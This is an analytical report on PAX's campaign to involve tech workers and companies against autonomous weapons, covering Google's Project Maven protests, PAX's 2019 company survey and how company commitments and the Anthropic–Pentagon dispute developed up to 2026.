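# PAX and the technology sector: tech workers, company commitments and autonomous weapons

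## PAX, Project Maven and the appeal to tech workers

PAX is a Dutch peace organisation whose campaigns include one for a treaty against weapons that choose and attack their own targets. It grew out of two church-based groups: the Dutch branch of Pax Christi, which dates from 1948, and the Inter-church Peace Council (IKV), which nine denominations set up in 1966. The two joined forces in 2006 and took the name PAX in 2014, according to PAX's own history. Its staff first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011. Two years later, PAX and other non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has since grown to more than 200 groups in over 60 countries, according to PAX's *Killer Robots*. Most of this work addresses governments. Since 2018, when Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract, PAX has also addressed the companies that make the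 underlying technology and their staff.

PAX uses "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. Campaigners say "killer robot", and the term in UN texts is "lethal autonomous weapons system". Once activated, such a weapon can strike for some time without further approval, so the user does not know exactly where or when it will attack. PAX wants to keep meaningful human control over any use of force, meaning that a person understands the attack, decides on it and answers for it. PAX holds that leaving a decision over life and death to a machine is wrong in itself, and that nobody would clearly be responsible if the machine broke the laws of war. It also expects such weapons to lower the threshold for war and perhaps to start one by accident.

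Autonomous weapons concern technology companies because much of what they make, such as cloud computing and image recognition, is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. The Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* explains that a company that helps a military solve a harmless problem cannot currently ensure that the same program will not later help to kill someone. This is new for staff. Eaves (2018) observed in *Tech workers revolt* that people who joined Raytheon knew they would build war machines, but that it has since become much harder to tell which companies are weapons makers.

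### Project Maven and the revolt at Google

Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described it as the Pentagon's first attempt to use deep learning on a par with the best commercial systems in a combat theatre. The military had millions of hours of video and too few people to watch it. Maven's staff labelled footage by hand to train computer-vision software to pick out objects in new footage, beginning with 38 classes that mattered in the fight against Islamic State. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He added, in the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, that AI would not be "selecting a target" in combat any time soon.

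Maven found objects in images and people reviewed what it had found, so it was not an autonomous weapon in PAX's sense. The dispute at Google was about what such software would lead to and whether Google should do military work at all.

Google won its 18-month Maven contract in September 2017 and tried to conceal it behind a contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). Executives later played down the deal as worth only $9 million, though the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Many employees first heard of the contract in late February 2018, when word spread internally, and the press reported it in March. An open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, became public in early April with some 3,000 signatures. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full text, which begins, "We believe that Google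 should not be in the business of war." The signatories wanted Pichai to cancel Maven at once, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that her assurance ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it for those tasks. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

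Google's defence was that the software flagged images for human review and was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. The company also maintained that it was only supplying open-source software. Gizmodo (2018) noted that this was awkward for the protesters, because the Pentagon could go on using open-source code whether or not Google took its money. Academics who supported the employees in May pointed out, however, that Google was supplying engineering expertise and assistance along with the code.

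Their open letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, had 1,179 signatures by 25 June. ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is a group of scholars and another founder of the Campaign. The letter contains the fullest argument that Maven could lead to an autonomous weapon. The signatories wrote that as commanders come to trust the algorithms, they will be tempted to reduce human review or drop it. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones, and the signatories thought it would then take little more to let drones kill without supervision. This was a forecast about how armies behave, and nobody could test it in 2018. The signatories also objected, independently of that forecast, that Maven would involve Google in targeted killing, including strikes on people whom analysts single out by probabilities drawn from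 surveillance rather than by anything they are known to have done. They asked Google to end the contract, to keep its technology and its users' data out of military operations, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

That same week, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. Some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare, and others were leaving mainly because they felt executives had stopped listening.

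PAX publicly backed the academics' letter in *Google, stop working with the Pentagon*, when the letter had a little over 300 signatures. Miriam Struyk of PAX said the industry "has to realise that cooperating with military projects can have far-reaching consequences", and gave the development of autonomous weapons as an example. Struyk called Google's standpoint significant because technology companies could play a crucial role in preventing such weapons.

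The demand in PAX's headline went further than Struyk's. It also went further than the position of the wider Campaign, which does not ask companies to stop working with militaries, as its Silicon Valley lead explained (Kosmyna, in *The Power of a Question in Silicon Valley*). By September 2019 PAX had taken much the same position as the Campaign. Its staff wrote in Clingendael Spectator's *Don't Be Evil* that military AI was not necessarily a problem, for instance in navigation or refuelling, and that companies should state where they draw the line.

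On Friday 1 June 2018 Greene told the cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). By then more than 4,000 employees had signed. Three people told Gizmodo that Greene had also said Google would not choose the project today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. This paraphrase, relayed in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), is the closest thing to an official explanation. The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it was to run for nine more months, and The Intercept learned that Google had not promised to refuse other military contracts for AI.

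A week later, Google released a weaker version of the policy they had asked for. In its AI Principles, it undertook not to design or deploy certain applications, including weapons "or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause" injury to people, or to "directly facilitate" it. Google would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The scope of the weapons clause depends heavily on the words "principal" and "directly". Software that labels objects in drone video for an analyst has a principal purpose other than injury, at least as Google described it, so the clause may not have kept Google out of Maven. The Arms Control Association thought it unclear whether the principles could prevent similar programmes. Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company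 to them, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

### Why PAX turned to tech workers

PAX took the Project Maven episode as evidence that staff could influence a very large company. In 2019 it started Reprogramming War, a project to engage the private sector, and counted it among its main work that year. As part of the project, PAX published *Don't be evil?*, a survey of 50 technology companies. PAX's case for involving employees begins with the claim that many of them know little about what they are working on. It wanted companies to tell them and to let them discuss their concerns openly, and it used the accounts of two tech workers who had resigned over military work to support that demand.

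Laura Nolan, who had worked at Google for more than five years, wrote about the PAX survey in the International Business Times. She said she learned only later that the company had signed secret contracts for Maven. She did not want her work to become part of the "kill chain", the sequence of identifying a target, sending force and destroying it. She signed the employees' letter and campaigned inside the company, then left. Nolan proposed strict contract terms on how customers may use a technology, audits to check compliance, and a duty to inform employees whenever their work has a military application.

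Liz O'Sullivan worked for Clarifai, a smaller image-recognition company that was also involved in Maven. In January 2019 she asked its chief executive, Matt Zeiler, to sign a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. As she recounts in ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company’s Work* (2019), Zeiler called a companywide meeting and said the company was willing to sell autonomous weapons technology to the US government, and she quit. She wrote that there was "absolutely no way for a tech worker to tell" whether Maven was about counting things, as the Pentagon claimed, or was a targeting system for autonomous drones.

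O'Sullivan's remark supports PAX's demand for openness, but it also shows a weakness in relying on staff, who cannot object to a project if they don't know what it is for. Amr Gaber, a software engineer who co-wrote the letter, said the protest at Google began only because whistleblowers shared the news on company forums (Gaber (2018), in *Transcript of UN remarks by Amr Gaber at CCW*). Gaber also said that some co-workers on another Google project, Dragonfly, did not know what they were working on because the company had hidden the project's true nature from them.

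Employees who do find out have some power, because their employers cannot easily replace them. Eaves called them their companies' most valuable assets, and the Google letter's warning about talent reminded Pichai of this. One of those who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join. Employees can also threaten a company's reputation, which gives them the most power at a company with billions of ordinary users. Greene's reported remark about the backlash suggests that this pressure worked. Another sign came in October 2018, when Google announced that it would not bid for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that Greene's division had been pursuing. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Rise of the tech workers* attributes the decision to a possible conflict with the new principles.

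Microsoft is a less encouraging case. In October 2018 its employees published an open letter asking the company not to bid for JEDI, a programme that a Pentagon official had described as "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". A month later, news broke of a $480 million contract to supply the US military with 100,000 HoloLens headsets. Microsoft had designed these augmented-reality goggles for gamers, technicians and doctors, and the army wanted them for training and combat. In February 2019 employees protested again in a letter to the chief executive and the president. PAX's staff used HoloLens as their main example of a civilian product that had ended up on the battlefield. In September 2019 they recorded that Microsoft was still bidding for JEDI. Fortune's report on Maven offers a possible explanation. Google had historically avoided most military work, while Microsoft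 and Amazon already dominated the sale of cloud services to the government. A company with an established military business has more to lose by giving in to protests and less of a peaceful image to protect.

Nor did Google's departure stop Maven. O'Sullivan wrote in March 2019 that Microsoft, Amazon and start-ups such as Clarifai were working on it.

### What PAX and the Campaign asked of workers

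In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, PAX suggested that employees could voice their concerns and start internal discussions, and it referred them to the Campaign's website for anything more.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *10 Ways for Tech Workers to Get Involved* lists actions from the least effort to the most. The first is signing a pledge not to take part in developing autonomous weapons. Further on, the Campaign suggests asking at a company meeting whether the chief executive would accept a lucrative contract for such weapons, and what limits exist on the use of a dual-use product. Workers can also write to their members of parliament or travel to Geneva to press diplomats. The last action is to become a whistleblower, for which the Campaign offers to arrange legal help, journalists and support from other whistleblowers. This goes much further than PAX's "internal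 discussions" and may have much more serious consequences for the worker.

The Campaign also did most of the in-person outreach. It employed Marta Kosmyna in San Francisco, sent speakers to technology conferences and chalked slogans near the New York offices of Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir and Clarifai. Nolan, who began campaigning for it in 2018, made a technical case to fellow engineers in *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*. She argued that testing cannot find every bug and that nobody has yet built a computer system that cannot be hacked. She also described automation bias, people's tendency to believe what a computer suggests, and cited operators' overconfidence in the Patriot missile system as a factor in several friendly-fire incidents. This last argument applies not only to autonomous weapons but to any system, including Maven, whose makers cite human checks on its output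 as a safeguard.

Gaber also spoke at a Campaign briefing, on 28 August 2018, to delegates at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Speaking in a personal capacity, Gaber wanted more than PAX did, calling a ban on autonomous weapons "an elementary first step" and saying that governments should also protect whistleblowers and support employees who were demanding a share in their companies' decisions. Gaber criticised facial recognition for the police and software for immigration enforcement as well, which PAX's appeal to tech workers does not cover.

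### How much PAX contributed to Google's retreat

Gaber told the delegates that 4,000 signatures had not been enough. Gaber credited "a combination of workers, academics, students and outside groups" with getting Google to step back, and named four organisations: the Tech Workers Coalition, Coworker.org, the Campaign and ICRAC. PAX was not among them, so this account gives it credit only through the coalition it helped to found. Gaber's praise for the Campaign also carries somewhat less weight because Gaber was a guest at its event. Nolan credits objections like her own, and PAX's staff wrote only, in their 2019 article, that Google decided not to renew the contract after its employees' letter.

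The order of events supports the same conclusion. The Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, wrote to Google on 12 March 2018, about three weeks before the employees' letter became public, inviting the company to renounce work on autonomous weapons and to support a treaty (Wareham (2018)). The Michael Dukakis Institute reported that Google's representatives entered into a dialogue and supplied a statement that the Maven work was "for non-offensive purposes". The company was giving everyone the same defence. It changed its policy only after thousands of its staff had signed the letter and some had begun to leave. PAX's statement came about two weeks before Greene's announcement, when the protest was already well under way, and it endorsed a letter that others had written in support of the employees. It is hard to believe that Google would have decided differently without PAX's statement.

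The outside groups probably had more influence on what the protest was about. In their letter, Google's employees wrote of war, surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes", but did not mention autonomous weapons or a treaty. The Campaign linked Project Maven to both in March, the academics did so in May, and PAX repeated the link. Google followed them only in part, with principles that covered weapons in general but left out the treaty.

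## What PAX asked of companies in 2019 and how they answered

In August 2019 PAX published *Don't be evil?*, a survey that graded 50 technology companies by the risk that their work would contribute to autonomous weapons. Frank Slijper was the lead author, and the title comes from a former Google motto. The survey was one of four reports in the Reprogramming War project, each on a group that could help to develop such weapons: states, technology companies, arms producers, and universities and research institutes. The report on states, PAX's *The State of AI*, covered military AI in seven countries and called on the private sector to agree not to work on autonomous weapons. In the survey, PAX made the same request of individual companies.

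According to PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, the companies came from 12 countries and worked in at least one of six fields: big tech, hardware, AI software and system integration, pattern recognition, autonomous and swarming aircraft, and ground robots. Twenty were American, nine Chinese and six Israeli. The list included Apple and Samsung as well as small firms such as AerialX, a Canadian maker of drones that destroy other drones. PAX picked companies whose technology could be useful in an autonomous weapon, so its totals don't show how the technology sector as a whole behaves.

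PAX sent each company a short questionnaire about its current activities and its policies on autonomous weapons. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) includes the two questions PAX sent to arms producers later that year, and the technology companies probably received much the same ones. The first was whether the company was researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them. The possible answers were yes, no or "prefer not to answer". The second was whether the company had a policy to ensure that its work did not contribute to such weapons and, if not, why. PAX's analysts then combined the replies with published material about each company (Klare, 2019, *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*).

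### How the ranking worked

PAX ranked the companies on three criteria: whether a company was developing technology that could be relevant to autonomous weapons, whether it worked on relevant military projects, and whether it had committed not to contribute to such weapons. Since PAX had chosen the companies for their relevant technology, the grades depended in practice on the other two criteria. Seven companies were graded "best practice", 22 "medium concern" and 21 "high concern".

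PAX rated a company as high concern if it had relevant technology and military projects but had made no commitment. A company could receive this rating without building an autonomous weapon, a point that readers of PAX's headline about putting the world at risk might easily miss.

AerialX shows most clearly how PAX judged which technology was relevant. The company's DroneBullet looks like a miniature missile, flies at up to 200 km/h and uses machine vision to identify, track and ram drones from an approved set of targets. PAX argued that the same system could easily work with a different set of targets. AerialX was already adapting it into a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area looking for a target to strike.

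PAX's press release and outside accounts differ on how a company avoided a rating of high concern. According to the press release, the company had to make a commitment. *New Report* (Gronlund, 2019), which lists all 50 grades, describes a rule under which a reply could be enough. Companies with military work were rated medium concern if they replied that they were not working on autonomous weapons, and high concern if they did not reply. Companies with no known military work that did not reply were also rated medium concern.

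IBM's grade fits only the second version. The company had long built supercomputers for nuclear weapons research and was doing research on military intelligence for the US Marine Corps. It told PAX that it was not currently developing autonomous weapons, but this did not commit it to staying out of the field. PAX nevertheless graded it medium concern. Oracle, like IBM, had bid for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract, and failed to qualify. PAX graded Oracle high concern, and Gronlund records no reply from the company, so IBM's statement may account for the difference between the two grades.

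Google was the only large American company that PAX rated as best practice. It referred PAX to its AI Principles and added that it had set up a formal review structure, which had completed more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals. For each one, reviewers assessed how severe and how likely the best and worst outcomes were. Google's published reply does not include the number of deals the reviewers turned down, which would have been more useful. PAX later summarised Google's policy as a promise not to develop AI for weapons systems. That is broader than Google's own wording, which included the qualifiers "principal" and "directly".

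Microsoft was bidding for JEDI and had the HoloLens contract with the US military, so it needed to give PAX some assurance. One of its research directors replied, but PAX did not accept the reply as company policy and rated Microsoft as high concern. This was strict but reasonable, because a research director cannot normally decide what a company sells. Amazon, then the likely winner of JEDI, did not reply and received the same rating. Its chief executive had publicly warned that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. On its page for the report, PAX wrote that both companies had "so far refused to say no to killer robots", which obscures the fact that Microsoft had replied, though without authority, and Amazon had not.

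Clarifai declined to take part because weapons were not its focus. PAX rated it as high concern and, in the press release, listed it among companies that "did not reply to numerous requests to clearly define their position". Liz O'Sullivan's account of why she resigned from Clarifai is some independent evidence for that rating.

Apple, which develops facial and speech recognition, did not answer PAX, and PAX's table lists no military project for it. PAX graded it medium concern, as it did Facebook and Samsung.

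### The seven best-practice companies

All seven companies in the top group had answered PAX, but they had promised very different things.

| Company | Relevant business | What it told PAX |
|---|---|---|
| Google (US) | AI, facial recognition | It will not design or deploy AI for weapons as its principles define them, and it reviews projects and deals |
| SoftBank (Japan) | Telecoms, robotics | It has no weapons business and does not intend to develop technology for military use |
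| VisionLabs (Russia) | Visual recognition | Its contracts prohibit military use, and it monitors what its partners build |
| Animal Dynamics (UK) | Autonomous drones | It will not weaponise its products |
| Arbe Robotics (Israel) | Technology for autonomous vehicles | It will sign agreements in which customers confirm that they make no military use of its technology |
| General Robotics (Israel) | Ground robots, some of them armed | It does not allow lethal autonomous weapons without human supervision and a final human decision |
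| Hivemapper (US) | 3-D maps made from video | Its chief executive wants humans to control all lethal decisions |

VisionLabs had the most concrete safeguards, because a contract gives it legal grounds to act against a customer and monitoring gives it some chance of noticing a breach. SoftBank, which then owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics, stated its philosophy and intentions.

Animal Dynamics based its promise on its company charter and its relationship with Oxford University, where it had originated. The promise had some practical significance because the British defence ministry's research laboratory had funded the company's Skeeter drone, and Animal Dynamics had just taken over a software developer whose flight-control program allowed Skeeter to fly in swarms. Its chief executive, Alex Caccia, told PAX that trying to halt the technical development of autonomy was futile, but that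 legislation against harmful uses was urgent.

General Robotics is the most surprising company in the group, because it supplies counter-terrorist units and makes the Dogo, an armed robot that an operator controls remotely. Its grade follows from PAX's position, since PAX objects only to weapons without meaningful human control. But a reader who saw the company listed next to SoftBank could easily assume that neither was in the arms business.

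Hivemapper's rating is harder to defend. Its chief executive expressed a wish about the world but did not state a policy on what customers may do with the company's maps. Percepto, an Israeli maker of industrial patrol drones, told PAX that lethal weapons were "completely out of the scope of our work", but PAX still rated it a medium concern. PAX may have marked Percepto down for having no policy, but then it is unclear why it accepted Hivemapper's answer.

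### What PAX wanted companies to do

PAX asked companies to commit publicly not to contribute to the development of autonomous weapons. It cited as an example a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, which more than 240 companies and organisations and more than 3,200 individuals had signed by September 2019. PAX also asked companies to turn the commitment into a policy. An ethics committee would assess each new project, and the company would examine all the technology it developed for possible uses and consequences. Contracts, especially those with defence ministries and arms producers, would include a clause forbidding use in autonomous weapons. Companies would also inform their employees and hear their concerns.

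The committee can stop a project before the company signs a contract. After delivery, the company has little say in how a customer uses its software unless the contract includes the clause. Even then, the company would struggle to detect a breach inside a classified military programme, and it might hesitate to sue a defence ministry that was also a major customer.

None of the three ranking criteria concerned employees, so the request about them did not affect the ranking. Google was therefore rated best practice even though it had been secretive with its own staff about Project Maven. The omission was significant because PAX was counting on tech workers to raise objections. PAX could have asked companies whether they tell engineers about the military uses of their work.

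PAX's main reason for these requests was that a company could contribute to an autonomous weapon without meaning to. Daan Kayser, who led PAX's work on the subject, called clear and public policies "an essential strategy" for preventing this. PAX also wanted to give the debate a factual basis. Klare, who was outside PAX, added that without an international agreement, more of the responsibility falls on the executives of large technology firms. If some of them refrain while others are eager to sell, the weapons may still be developed.

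PAX did not expect company policies to be enough. Slijper wrote in November 2019 that each company that speaks out strengthens the norm of human control, but that states should lead the way to a ban. Without a ban, he wrote, an arms race would push less responsible companies to remove the human from the decision.

### Weaknesses of the method

A company with military contracts could improve its grade by answering the questionnaire, as IBM's case suggests. PAX had a reasonable motive for rewarding answers, since it wanted disclosure. Employees and journalists can hold a company to a published answer. But a company may ignore an advocacy group's questionnaire for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons, so the high-concern group mixed very different cases. It included SparkCognition, an American AI company whose founder believed that restrictions on autonomous weapons would stifle progress,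 and Intel, which was listed for working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a platform for handling data.

PAX also did not audit the replies. It could compare them with public information, but it had no access to VisionLabs's contracts or the files of Google's reviewers. Project Maven had already shown the limits of public information. Under PAX's rule, a company that did not reply would receive a better grade if its military contracts were secret than if they were public.

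This may have affected the results for China. Seven of the nine Chinese companies were rated medium concern, and Gronlund does not quote a survey reply from any of the nine. These ratings may reflect how little outsiders knew about the companies' military work. Slijper notes that in the later survey of arms producers, emails to four of the largest Chinese firms bounced, so some of the companies that PAX recorded as not replying may never have seen the questions.

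The table also left out human rights concerns other than autonomous weapons, so its grades were little help to someone worried about surveillance. PAX graded Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company, medium concern, although it reportedly used face scans from a police ministry database with files on nearly every Chinese citizen. PAX was not entirely consistent, because it graded two other Chinese companies, SenseTime and Yitu, high concern when the only projects the table listed for them were for the police.

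These faults matter most for comparisons between individual companies. The finding that only seven of the 50 had given PAX an assurance it considered adequate is more reliable, because it does not depend on what the companies that did not reply were doing. Some of the seven assurances were weak, so if anything seven is too high.

In November 2019 PAX published *Slippery Slope*, a similar survey of 50 arms producers. It rated four as best practice (Leonardo, Milrem, QinetiQ and the Volvo subsidiary Arquus), 16 as medium concern and 30 as high concern. Only 11 companies responded and eight answered the questions, so PAX judged most of the arms producers, like several of the largest technology companies, on public information.

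### After publication

PAX sometimes pressed a company beyond its first answer. Milrem, an Estonian company, makes ground robots on which other firms mount weapons. It said that humans should always keep control, and PAX asked how this applied to its vehicles and to the companies it worked with. Milrem replied that navigation was the only thing its vehicles could do autonomously and that it chose partners who shared its values. Slijper quoted these answers and invited companies that had been silent to make their positions public.

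After the two surveys appeared, neither PAX nor the graded technology companies seem to have published an account of meetings about the grades, or of any policy change that resulted from them. PAX may have held such meetings in private, so the lack of a public record does not prove that companies ignored it. Without such a record, though, outsiders cannot credit the surveys with changing any company's conduct. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026), to which PAX contributed, lists as a key finding that companies have abandoned their own red lines.

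## What became of company commitments after 2019

In June 2026, PAX and Privacy International, a British group that campaigns against surveillance, published *When algorithms go to war*, the closest thing to a sequel to the 2019 survey, though its design is quite different. They profiled 17 companies: four makers of computing hardware (AMD, Cisco, IBM and Nvidia), six technology giants (Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX), the newer defence-technology firms Anduril and Palantir, and the world's five largest arms producers. They chose the technology giants by market value and military contracts, deliberately favoured the biggest companies, and looked only briefly at China.

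The two organisations worked from public sources up to early May 2026, and neither mentions sending the companies a new questionnaire. A company that had tightened its internal rules without announcing it would therefore have had no chance to report the change.

This makes a firm-by-firm comparison with 2019 impossible. Six of the technology companies appear in both studies, but Google is the only one of the seven "best practice" companies that PAX profiled again, so the new report cannot show whether VisionLabs still forbids military use in its contracts. In 2019 PAX asked about autonomous weapons, while the 2026 report also covers surveillance and decision-support systems, meaning software that proposes targets or actions to a commander who formally decides. A company could therefore look much worse in 2026 without moving any closer to building an autonomous weapon.

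The finding that companies have abandoned their red lines is also too broad. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had made no commitment in 2019 that PAX accepted, so they had little to abandon, but they have since taken on more military and intelligence work. According to PAX and Privacy International, Alphabet, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle won a cloud contract with the US intelligence agencies in 2020 that is probably worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. Two years later the National Security Agency awarded Amazon another cloud contract, worth up to $10 billion. Nvidia's chips have been found in both Russian drones and American fighter jets, which suggests that makers of general-purpose hardware have little control over where it ends up. Google, Meta and OpenAI are the clearest examples of companies that dropped or loosened a published restriction.

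### Google from 2019 to 2026

PAX had doubts about Google's policy early on. In *Save Your University from Killer Robots*, a Stop Killer Robots booklet that it produced for students, PAX presented the policy as proof of what workers can achieve together, but warned that "the devil is in the detail" and that Google had yet to show how it would implement the policy. PAX also overstated the policy by telling students that Google's technology "may not be used for weapons systems", when Google had only limited what the company itself would design or deploy.

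That difference became important in 2021, when Google stated that its principles covered only custom AI work, meaning systems it builds for a particular customer. They did not cover a military renting ordinary cloud computing to run its own software. The wording of the principles allows this reading, since a company that rents out servers does not design what its customers run. But it is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier concern that JEDI, also a contract for general cloud services, might conflict with the principles.

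The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth up to $9 billion. Google had not changed its weapons clause when the Pentagon chose it in December 2022 as one of four suppliers, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

In February 2025 Google deleted the weapons clause from its AI principles, together with the rest of the list of applications it had promised not to pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Employees could check a particular contract against the old clause, but the new wording leaves far more to Google's own judgement, and no treaty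 yet prohibits autonomous weapons.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, which employees opposed in a letter. Neither outsiders nor most of the company's own engineers can easily learn what a customer does with a model on a classified network.

Google would probably now rate as a high concern under PAX's 2019 criteria, although PAX has not graded it again. Google's deletion of the clause in 2025 got the most attention, but the clause had not stopped Google from joining the Pentagon's main cloud contract more than two years earlier.

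### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

The strongest evidence that company policy can work comes from Microsoft, which PAX had rated as high concern. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud on a vast scale. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, found evidence for parts of the report, and in September cut off an Israeli defence ministry unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services.

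Microsoft, a large supplier, had enforced its own terms against a military customer during a war. It could do so because its cloud service runs on its own machines, so it can switch the service off. But an earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Journalists used leaks to uncover what that review had missed. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and PAX and Privacy International wrote in 2026 that it reportedly had a "footprint in all major military infrastructures" in Israel. The case concerned surveillance, so it is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. A company would probably find it harder to detect how a customer chooses targets than to notice an enormous archive of phone calls.

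Meta had less control over its product because anyone can download its Llama language models. The terms of use prohibited military applications until November 2024, but that month Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had used an early version. Meta then made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. It has since begun working with Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. PAX, which in 2019 had listed no military project for Facebook, now describes Meta as a latecomer that "quickly embraced" military partners.

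OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024 but still forbade using its models to develop weapons. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril on defences against drones. OpenAI, Alphabet and SpaceX now supply GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, and PAX expects those contracts to grow significantly.

### The companies' case for military work

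Google and Meta both defend their changes by arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Meta presented its exception as a way to help the United States and its allies stay ahead of China. On this view, a company that abstains lets governments with fewer scruples take the lead.

Microsoft made a different case as early as October 2018, when its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the people who defend the country should have access to its best technology. He added that a company can help shape how governments use AI only if it stays involved. When employees objected to the HoloLens contract a few months later, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that citizens of democracies had elected to protect their freedom.

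Nadella's argument is the most serious of these. No voter chose the executives of Microsoft or Google, and it would be odd for them to decide how a democracy may defend itself. But the argument is stronger against a company that tries to direct military operations than against one that declines to sell a product. Microsoft has also made an exception to it, cutting off services to the military of an elected government in Israel. PAX's answer is partly about who is in office. It points out that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), has advocated "maximum lethality" and expressed disdain for "stupid rules of engagement" meant to limit harm to civilians. It also worries that the largest technology companies have become unusually close to the government whose judgement they say they defer to.

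### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to keep two restrictions after its government customer had told it to drop them. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

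Anthropic's objection was narrower than PAX's. Amodei was willing to work with the military and shared the view that democracies should lead in AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable for them, but he allowed that such weapons might one day be necessary for defence. PAX's objection was moral and would remain however reliable the models became.

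The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. In early March it ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by considering Claude too risky for its contractors while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The company estimated that the cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

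Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

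Anthropic had the kind of contract clause that PAX recommended in 2019. Such a clause means little unless the company can enforce it, but the court accepted the suspicion that Anthropic was ready to interfere with its own product as grounds for excluding the company. Other Pentagon suppliers now have a reason to avoid both such clauses and the technical means of enforcing them.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude, despite Anthropic's victory in California. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were already planning to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse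 (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

PAX gives Anthropic little credit for the refusal. In their summary of the 2026 report, PAX and Privacy International note that the Pentagon dropped the company over its two conditions, but add that the US military has reportedly used AI models, Claude in particular, in offensive operations in Venezuela and Iran. Neither condition ruled this out, because a model that helps a human commander plan an attack is not an autonomous weapon. PAX demands more than it did in 2019, and now wants companies to stop supplying AI for any use of force until there are international rules. By PAX's 2019 standard, Anthropic's contract terms would have compared well with most of the seven "best practice" assurances.

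A supplier may also not know how its technology is used in military operations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. He also said that a human makes the final decision in such operations.

### Workers after 2018

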